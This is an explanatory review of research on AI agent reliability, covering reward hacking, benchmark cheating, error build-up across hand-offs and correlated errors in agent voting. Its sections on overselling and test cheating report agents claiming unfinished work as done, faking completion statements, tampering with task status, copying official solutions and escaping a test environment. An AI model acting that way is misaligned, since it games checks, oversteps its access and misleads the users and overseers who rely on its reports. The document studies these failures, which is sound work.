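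People can also change the proxy along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, a person who keeps replacing the proxy can reach the best possible outcome. Neth answers that this requires measuring every attribute and how much each one matters, and people use proxies because they can't do that. Neth's more modest advice is to stop when things start getting worse and then look for a better proxy, which requires only a sense of whether things are improving. Social media companies might be able to tell, but the bicycle company will have to wait two or three years to find out.

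### Agents that oversell their work

The theory does not establish how current models behave, and much of the evidence about ordinary use is anecdotal. The most detailed account is an April 2026 Redwood Research post by Greenblatt, which describes agents that stop early, play down problems and present unfinished work as complete. His impression was that models' ability to make their work look good was improving faster than their ability to do it, especially where the work was hard to check.

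One agent built a dataset of questions that required several steps of reasoning, but the questions already contained part of the answer. When asked to show some of the data, it displayed a neatly formatted sample and didn't mention the problem. It identified the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any issues. Another agent ran a script to set up new computers and reported that the job was done, even though it had received error messages.

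Greenblatt used a checklist to try to keep the agent from stopping early. The agent could finish only by producing a set sentence confirming that it had thoroughly completed the task and the whole checklist. Sometimes it produced the sentence even when it hadn't completed them. The sentence was a proxy for finished work and was much easier to produce than the work.

Claude Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5, which Greenblatt attributed mostly to the newer model's larger working memory. He also saw it cheat much more, but he had started giving it harder tasks at about the same time, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves. On some kinds of very hard task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

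Greenblatt thought his hard, loosely supervised tasks made the behaviour more common and easier to see than in typical use. He often couldn't tell whether an agent was trying to look successful or wasn't good enough at the task.

A commenter on the Redwood Research page reported seeing similar behaviour in AI Village, a public experiment with groups of agents. Agents there "completed" a hacking challenge by changing the status of the tasks, and used a chess program in a tournament meant to be between agents. Another commenter expected attempts to automate alignment research to involve a lot of reward hacking, but also real progress.

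Business users have reported similar cases. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) describes a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. It claimed to have finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent, Codex, sometimes falsely claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks.

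Part of the explanation may be that developers reward conflicting things. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders favoured long answers because they looked thorough. Long answers are expensive, so developers then pushed models to be concise, and models pushed too far do less than users asked. A director at the chip company AMD audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and called the tool "lazy". Anthropic blamed several technical problems, including an attempt to make the model more concise. A fault like this can appear in one version and disappear in the next, so it doesn't show a lasting trend.

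Greenblatt expected improvement. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year and a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. Both estimates are for tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6, so a model that handles the old tasks honestly but oversells its work on harder ones wouldn't count as a success. He also thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the result.

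### How often models cheat on tests

Cheating on coding tests is easier to count. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 attempts that had passed a benchmark to see whether the agents had earned the pass. They counted a violation only where the record showed how the agent cheated, that it knowingly chose to, and that it meant to affect its grade. The most common method was to find the official solution in the project's change history.

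The largest swings were on SWEBench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. The table gives the share of passed tasks on which Luo and colleagues confirmed a violation.

| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

For a while, more capable models cheated far more. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Nolan in July that recent leading models were much more inclined to cheat and lie than earlier ones, which fits the middle column. The cheating rate then fell sharply with each company's next release.

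The comparison is rough because the models didn't all run with the same software or the same access to the internet and the stored history. The figures also leave out failed attempts, so a model that stops cheating on a task it can't solve disappears from the count for that task. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those. But this explains little of the drop in cheating, because on the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 cheated on 24 and Fable 5.1 on 4. GPT-6 Astra passed only 8 fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it apparently solved most of them properly.

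On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, the rates were much lower, and most of the reported changes were increases. GPT-5.5 cheated on 1.3% of passed tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 12.8%. The rate also rose from 1.5% for Fable 5 to 3.0% for Fable 5.1, but a single task can account for a difference that small. How often a model cheats evidently depends a great deal on what it can access during the benchmark.

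Other benchmarks give different results because they measure different things. *SpecBench* (2026) compares an agent's results on tests it can see with its results on hidden tests of the same software. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so their gaps were smaller, but even the strongest model had a gap. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

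The 0% for Opus 4.5 is striking because it is one of the two models that Greenblatt found so prone to overselling. The two results are compatible, though, because the benchmark counted particular exploits in prepared tasks, while Greenblatt described skipped work and misleading summaries on long, open-ended tasks.

Developers' own tests often use impossible tasks, where any apparent success must come from cheating. According to the Redwood Research post, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview cheated about 20% of the time on such tasks, even with clear instructions not to. This rate was similar to that of earlier models, although Anthropic was probably trying to lower it. Bowkis and colleagues cite a higher rate of 45% for Opus 4.7, but it may come from different conditions.

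*Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) also found the problem far from solved. It tested leading models on tasks that they pass only some of the time, in an environment designed to resist cheating, but nearly every model tried to cheat on many different problems. Some recognised that they were being tested and still tried to cheat. Such tasks are at the edge of a model's ability, where Greenblatt also saw the most trouble.

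### A model that learned to sound like a lawyer

All these studies measure what finished models do. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) instead trained a model on a bad proxy to observe the gap between measure and aim as it developed. Their proxy rewarded legal answers for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correctness. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on yes-or-no legal questions and told it to end each response with its answer.

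The average proxy score rose from −0.5 to +1.7 during training, but the share of correct answers on 320 new questions fell from 50% to 7%. This was mostly because the model stopped giving answers in the required form, not because it switched to wrong answers. It used the required form 90% of the time before training and 11% afterwards.

The answers may be missing because the responses were cut off before the end. Each response was limited to 256 tokens, but the proxy rewarded lengths beyond that limit, so the model learned to fill the space. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether this happened or the model learned not to commit to an answer. When the model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before, but this is based on only about 35 answers.

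The researchers also tracked a "true reward" during training, which was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. It stayed near zero throughout and hardly showed the collapse, because a model that guesses and one that never answers both average about zero. A score they had designed to detect lawyerly padding also became useless, because it depended mostly on length and soon reached its maximum.

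The experiment can't show how common such failures are, because it used only one small model, one training run and a proxy that nobody would use for real legal work. It does show that a second measure gives little protection if it shares the first one's weakness, or if it scores giving no answer the same as guessing.

### Less gaming, or gaming that is harder to see

Wang and colleagues suggest that gaming changes form as models become more capable. Weaker models exploit surface features such as length. As capability grows, models start to invent plausible reasoning, then to exploit the biases of whoever judges them, and finally to tamper with the tests or tools themselves. If they are right, a fall in one kind of gaming may mean only that models have switched to another.

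Some cases fit the idea that the gap widens as AI gets better. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan reported that the models had inferred that the answers to their test might be stored there. Other ways of gaming a measure, such as padding an answer, don't take that kind of skill. Greenblatt judged from Anthropic's published tests that Mythos Preview probably misbehaved somewhat less than earlier models, but in more sophisticated ways when it did.

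These failures were spectacular, however, and people found them. Greenblatt had once expected widespread, blatant cheating that people would detect but struggle to eliminate. By April 2026 he thought it more likely that highly capable AI would produce poor work that looked good, and might not recognise that it was poor.

The count of confirmed cheating can't rule this out. Luo and colleagues required evidence of intent, so an agent that cheated without leaving a sign of its reasons would not appear in the table. Zero violations in 96 tasks is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if cheating had become almost invisible just as newer models became able to solve the same tasks. The simpler explanation is that the developers noticed this form of cheating and trained it away.

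Hidden tests distinguish the two possibilities better because they measure whether the software works, however an agent may have cheated. If models were only hiding their gaming better, confirmed violations would fall but the gap between visible and hidden test scores would remain. Stronger models have smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, which supports the optimistic view, at least for software with a clear specification.

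No comparable measurement exists for the kind of work Greenblatt was most worried about. A researcher can write hidden tests for a program, but testing a five-year sales forecast that way would require the next five years of sales figures. Greenblatt's own forecast runs to April 2027. If test-cheating has fallen further by then, that would be some evidence about coding, but experts would have to redo a sample of the harder work to find out whether agents had stopped overselling it.

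## Do errors grow along a chain of hand-offs?

Long jobs give agents many chances to make a mistake, even if each step is easy. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake spoils the whole job, then

chance that all *n* steps are right = *p*ⁿ.

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish ten steps without a mistake 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37% of the time. Williamson's model of hierarchies has the same form, with levels of management in place of steps.

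The formula can also be a reason for optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to calculate how many steps an agent can take before its chance of a perfect result falls to one half:

number of steps = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

If errors at each step are independent and any error ruins the job, an agent that is 99% accurate per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step job. An agent that is 99.9% accurate has the same chance of completing a job ten times as long, at 693 steps, yet the two would score almost the same on a short test.

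Both calculations assume that every step is equally risky, that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. They also treat a report with one wrong figure as a complete failure instead of counting its errors, so they can't show whether errors build up.

### Correction against breeding

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step adds 0.2 new errors on average. Each step also removes a share *c* of the errors already present, while those errors breed new ones at a rate *g*, as a wrong sales figure leads to a wrong forecast. Then

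errors after a step = errors before it × (1 + *g* − *c*) + 0.2.

If *c* is larger than *g*, the total levels off at 0.2 / (*c* − *g*). Otherwise it grows without limit. The table starts with no errors and sets *c* to 0.10.

| Breeding rate *g* | Errors after 10 steps | Errors after 50 steps | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 3.7 | Levels off at 4 |
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 10 | Grows by 0.2 a step |
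| 0.15 | 2.5 | 42 | Grows faster and faster |

After ten steps the three chains still look much alike, so a short trial may not show whether a company's errors will level off or multiply. People who expect errors to shrink implicitly assume that *c* will exceed *g*, while those who expect a build-up worry mostly about unnoticed errors, for which *c* is close to zero.

### Twenty edits to the same document

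*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures what happens when nobody corrects the work. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52 from Microsoft Research, covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes. The benchmark has 310 work environments, each with a real document and several editing tasks.

Every task comes with an instruction that reverses it. In one, a model splits a charity's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into one list in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing reference answers. For each field, they wrote a program that compares the content of the original and final documents. In a recipe, for example, the program treats 200 g of butter and 0.2 kg as the same, but 800 g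 as an error.

Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions. Each interaction is a new session in which the model receives the current documents and the next instruction but no record of earlier sessions. In this respect, it resembles a hand-off between agents. The researchers also added irrelevant files, like those in a real workplace.

They tested 19 models. The table gives the average score, which is roughly the percentage of content that survived, for five of them.

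| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The best three models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. Early scores predicted later ones poorly. Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5 after two interactions but finished almost 16 points ahead.

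Results varied by field. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models preserved at least 98% of the content, the threshold Laban and colleagues use for calling a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that threshold in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better with code and repetitive, structured files than with ordinary prose.

In a smaller test with GPT-5.4, each extra 1,000 tokens of document length lowered the score by 0.7 points after two interactions and by 3.6 points after 20. Letting four models read and write files and run code lowered their final scores by 6 points on average, though the software was basic and the researchers had left out tasks that a short program could do. When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions, scores kept falling, but more slowly. GPT-5.4's score fell from 73% after 20 interactions to 59%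 after 100.

### A few large failures

Individual runs had many nearly perfect round trips and a few disastrous ones, although the averages make it look as if each edit does a little damage. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever a single round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points. These failures accounted for about 80% of GPT-5.4's total loss and for even more of every other model's. Better models had fewer critical failures and had them later. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had had at least one, compared with 96% of GPT-4o's.

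This is evidence against the idea that delegated work decays mainly through many small errors. The loss also slowed, which suggests that errors were not causing more errors, at least on average. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in the first round trip, and 71.5% survived all ten. If it had kept losing 5.7% of the remaining content each time, only 56% would have survived, and even less if errors had led to more errors.

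Part of the slowdown may come from the design of the test. Most documents had fewer than ten editing tasks, so later round trips repeated earlier ones, which did much less damage than new tasks would have. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4 kept 87% of the content when it repeated a single task ten times and 67% when the tasks varied. Laban and colleagues expect that ten different tasks would have done more damage than their main test found. The slowdown may also occur because a badly damaged document has less content left to lose.

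Earlier mistakes probably caused some of the large failures. In about 8% of the steps with the worst scores, previous damage had made the next instruction impossible to carry out, for instance because the part of the document it referred to was gone. The study doesn't measure how many of the other large failures had earlier causes.

Large failures ought to be easier to catch than small ones, especially when content goes missing. For example, the total of a set of accounts should be the same before and after a model splits it into files. This kind of check works less well for content that is still there but wrong, which made up about three-quarters of the Claude models' loss.

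In the test behind the 25% figure, nobody looked at the documents between edits or asked the models to find faults, so *c* was close to zero by design. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how much damage AI does in normal use. The test covers only edits that a model can reverse, and it can't show which half of a round trip caused the damage. It may also understate the damage, because in about one in six of the steps the researchers sampled, the model did only part of the edit, which made it easier to undo.

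The scores also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.4 had a final score of 71.5, compared with 14.7 for a version of GPT-4o from 16 months earlier. Newer models have since replaced all three of the best models in the test. If progress has continued at a similar rate, the loss will now be considerably smaller, though better average scores could still hide an occasional large failure.

### Whether mistakes breed mistakes

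An error can cause others when later work uses the wrong result, as the analyst agent's forecast did. Sinha and colleagues found that a model can also become more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones, an effect they call self-conditioning.

Researchers gave models a list that paired common words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

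The researchers also scored each turn separately, by whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, so a model that started from a wrong total could still get the turn right. Accuracy fell over time even by this measure.

To find out why, they rewrote the record of earlier turns. When they made every earlier answer correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect on turn 100. When they put wrong answers in the record, accuracy on turn 100 fell, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models coped better with a long record, but wrong answers in it still made them less accurate. This may be because language models learn to continue text in the way it has been going, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

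Models that reason before they answer didn't have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 did as well on turn 100 when all the earlier answers in the record were wrong as when they were all correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training for success makes these models less likely to imitate earlier turns, or that they work out each turn from scratch because they no longer see their earlier reasoning. Since leading agents now generally reason before acting, earlier errors have probably become a less important cause of later ones.

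Self-conditioning may still occur in more complicated work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed records of failed attempts on three agent benchmarks and judged that something like it was involved in 20% of the failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. One shopping agent, for instance, got stuck rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These are rough estimates, because people can often disagree about which step in such a task was wrong.

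Asking models to recheck their previous total helped some of them at first, but the checking used up their working memory. Other models made new mistakes while rechecking. Showing a model only the last few turns worked better.

This suggests that a hand-off can sometimes reduce errors. A new agent that receives only the current total doesn't see a long record of bad answers. But, like the analyst agent with its mislabelled table, it gets no sign that the total is wrong.

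*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined agents that chose for themselves whether to hand work to others on large jobs, such as turning hundreds of documents into a planning brief. When Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable left a review incomplete, they overstated what they had done in 24 of 43 runs with helper agents (56%) and 63 of 85 runs without them (74%). Delegation evidently didn't make this misreporting inevitable. But the lower rate with helpers may not be due to delegation, since the agents delegated more on some jobs than on others.

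### How the risk changes during a long task

The research organisation METR uses more realistic tasks than adding up numbers, mostly in software, and times how long each takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to each AI agent's results to find the agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

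The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule that fitted METR's early results. Under this rule, an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of a task is the same however far it has got. Minutes are measured by the time a human would need. Each agent then has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

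Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to go right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have only about a 0.4% chance of success on 12-hour tasks, but their actual success rate was above 20%. They may have been better than agents at correcting their own mistakes, though Ord pointed out that averaging people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

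In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepts a newer analysis with one more adjustable number, *k*:

chance of success = 0.5^((length of task / 50% horizon)^*k*).

The hazard rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. The new estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows how much difference *k* makes for workers with the same 50% horizon.

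| Length of task | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

On this account, agents do better on very long tasks than Ord first thought, and worse on short ones. But a different curve fits the data about equally well, and it implies that agents can do tasks about twenty times as long with 99% reliability.

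A falling hazard rate would mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a job, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curve can't establish this. If half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success for each hour of work, and half are hard, with a 50% chance, the average success rate is 70% for one-hour tasks and 36% for four-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, 70% at one hour would imply only 24% at four hours, so the hazard rate appears to fall even though it is constant within every task.

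The same thing could explain part of the slowdown in DELEGATE-52. In the first round trip, 14% of GPT-5.4's runs had a critical failure. By the tenth, the risk was about 4% for runs that had not yet had one. Perhaps the runs with the most easily damaged documents had already failed.

Zhao also gave models the same steps in a short task and in a long one. At each step, the model had to multiply the previous result by one number and add another, taking both from lists in the instructions. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. A second model had an even larger drop, on longer tasks. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers, though for Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens to the instructions.

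These steps became harder before any earlier mistake could have affected them. A job can therefore go wrong more often as it gets longer, even if earlier errors don't cause later ones. Zhao also found that when the model received the correct result of step 24 and did the second half as a new task, its error rate went back to about that of a short task. This remedy works only if that result is correct, because a new agent that starts from a wrong result will carry the error forward.

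*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong in longer tasks, using more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude models at tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The researchers lengthened the tasks by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. The task length at which agents started to fail differed by field. Robot-control agents could fail after just a few consecutive steps, while web agents coped well with similar numbers.

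As the tasks got longer, bad planning and lost information became the main causes of failure. In one example, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data. An agent may also forget a restriction it read at the beginning. Either failure can happen without an earlier error. The researchers had a separate category for accumulated errors, but one attempt could belong to several categories, so the causes are hard to tell apart. An AI judge did most of the sorting, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a trial set of 40 attempts.

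### A million steps without an error

The clearest evidence that long chains don't have to fail comes from the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had managed five or six disks, but their success rate collapsed with more.

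Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed all the moves for 20 disks without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that doesn't reason before it answers, and gave every move to a new agent. Each agent received the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the new position.

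Several agents answered separately for each move, and the system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The disks moved only after the vote, so a mistake by one agent did not reach the next.

If an agent gives the right answer with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for a vote, then

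chance that the vote is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

Here *k* is the required lead in votes, not Ord's *k*. With 99% accuracy per step and no voting, the chance of completing a million steps is practically zero. Requiring a lead of three votes raises it to 34%, and a lead of four raises it to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a very long job needs few votes per step.

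The votes have to be frequent. If each agent made 50 moves before a vote, few would produce the same correct sequence. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost would rise exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

But Sinha and colleagues found that voting barely helped in their adding task, perhaps because the models often made the same mistake. A vote can only select the right answer if that answer is more common than any wrong one. The agents' errors also need to be mostly independent, and in the puzzle they were independent enough. In two trials on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times, though one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting.

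The puzzle suits this method in other ways. It divides into tiny steps, and the next agent needs to know nothing about the past beyond the position of the disks. Each step has one right move, so a program can count identical votes. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so they tested whether agents could follow a plan, not whether they could make one. They acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can solve the puzzle perfectly.

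Jobs such as copying figures from invoices or converting records to a new format have many of the same features, but a five-year sales forecast has few of them. Still, the bicycle company could use voting for parts of its report. If five researcher agents each read the sales source and voted on whether it included bikes without motors, they would probably outvote an agent that had misread it. But a vote among five analyst agents wouldn't help if they had all received the mislabelled table.

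### When chains compound and when they correct themselves

A chain tends to correct itself when something tests each result before later work depends on it. The test can be a vote, a calculation or a comparison with the original source. Testing more often can save a lot of repeated work. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and a perfect check can reject work but not repair it. If the check comes only at the end, agents must do the whole job 2.7 times on average, or 273 steps. If it comes after every ten steps, they redo only the ten that contain an error and need 111 steps on average.

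Errors tend to compound when later agents have nothing to compare the work with. An agent that receives a summary can check whether it is consistent, but not whether it is faithful to documents the agent has never seen. Each further hand-off can therefore lose more information, with less chance of recovering it. Passing on the original request and sources helps, but Zhao's experiment and DELEGATE-52 both suggest that longer inputs can themselves cause mistakes. It may be better to give the full material to a checker and only the relevant part to the agent doing the work.

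The same chain can correct some errors and multiply others. In a final example, each step adds 0.1 obvious errors and 0.1 hidden ones, and each existing error produces 0.05 new ones of the same kind per step. Each step also removes 50% of the obvious errors but only 1% of the hidden ones. After 50 steps, about 0.2 obvious errors and 15 hidden ones remain. Someone who assumed that the chain removed both kinds at the average rate of 25.5% would expect a total of about one.

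The bicycle company could therefore be wrong to assume that agents that reliably catch wrong sums will also catch a mislabelled table. To find out, it could mislabel a table on purpose and see how many agents pass it on.

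## Do parallel agents cancel or share each other's errors?

Parallel agents may all do the same task, in which case comparing their answers can remove errors. They may instead each do a different part of a larger job, which gives every agent a chance to add an error.

### Voting and assembly

Suppose the bicycle company asks three agents whether a sales source includes bikes without motors, and goes with the majority. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that two or three of them are wrong is

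3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose that in half of all cases something affects the three agents alike, such as a misleading heading in the source. In those cases they all give the same answer, which is still wrong 10% of the time, so voting makes no difference. The overall error rate is

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.028 = 0.064.

Adding agents hardly helps, because the rate is 5.04% with nine and cannot fall below 5% with any number. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a committee grows, its chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that a shared cause makes each member more likely to be wrong than right.

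The arithmetic is different when agents build separate parts. If 20 agents each write one part of a report, and each part independently has a 2% chance of a fault, the chance that the report contains at least one fault is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33.

Here shared causes can reduce the number of faulty reports. If the faults always occurred together, 2% of reports would be wrong in every part and the other 98% would be clean. The average would still be 0.4 faulty parts per report, but the company could rely on far more of its reports.

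The formula leaves out faults that don't belong to any one part. One agent may list prices with sales tax and another without it. Both lists are correct, but a comparison between them is wrong.

Passing votes through a layer of managers can also lose information. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers that report to a supervisor either directly or through three leads. If each worker independently errs 10% of the time, the paper's formulas give a wrong majority in 0.09% of cases when the supervisor sees all nine votes, and in 0.23% when each lead passes on only its group's verdict. Leads can avoid this loss by reporting how many votes each answer received. Both figures are far below the 5% that shared causes left in the earlier example.

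### How often models make the same mistake

Models can share errors even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested more than 350 models, mostly with multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

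The questions may explain part of this. A model that gets all the easy questions right will mainly miss those with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, and other good models will miss the same ones.

Shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

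Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *φ*).

Here *n* is the number of judges and *φ* (phi) is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. Kohli asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. *φ* was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. With the same *φ*, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

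The panel of nine judges was right 72% of the time. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On this dataset and two similar ones, the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in about one case in eleven.

These figures may overstate the problem. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. Some shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Human annotators scored 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes by the same measure, but this comparison favours them because human judgments also determined which answers counted as right.

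Voting cannot help when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was less than half that, so pairwise tests can make a large panel look safer than it is. However, 17 problems is a small sample, and a wrong answer key or an overly strict grader would also look like a shared failure. Chen had to regrade all the answers after finding that an earlier grader had misjudged wordy models.

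A company can choose a second model for its accuracy or for its difference from the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that includes both:

chance that both accept a false claim = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' chances of accepting a false claim, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, they share an error on 4.2% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. Leaving it at 0.36 but using a second model that accepts only 5% of false claims reduces it to 2.9%.

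The correlations in this example come from an experiment in which Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a company would do better to test particular pairs than to rely on the models having different makers.

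If a false approval would be especially damaging, a company can require more than a simple majority of votes to approve. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 models to show that the best threshold can change when the calculation includes shared errors.

Identical agents can also fail together by making a choice that would be fine if only some of them made it. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents sent requests to two places, A and B. A group could complete all eight jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. When all the agents in a group saw the same number in their instructions, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to A, and no group completed all eight jobs. When the agents in each group saw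 different numbers, total requests to A hardly changed, but nine groups completed all eight jobs.

### When a team does better than one agent

Most practical teams of agents divide the work instead of voting. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on equal computing budgets, using nine models and six sets of tasks. It covered 260 of the 270 possible configurations because one model was no longer available for two of the task sets.

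- In an independent team, agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, one agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets agents exchange some messages directly.

The table shows how the worst and best kinds of team changed the success rate for each set of tasks. The changes are relative, so a rise from 35% to 63% counts as an increase of about 81%.

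| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

On average, using a team made almost no difference. Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could study the news while others read company filings or examined operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make an item by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A team split this into separate research, inventory and crafting jobs, then spent much of its budget on messages.

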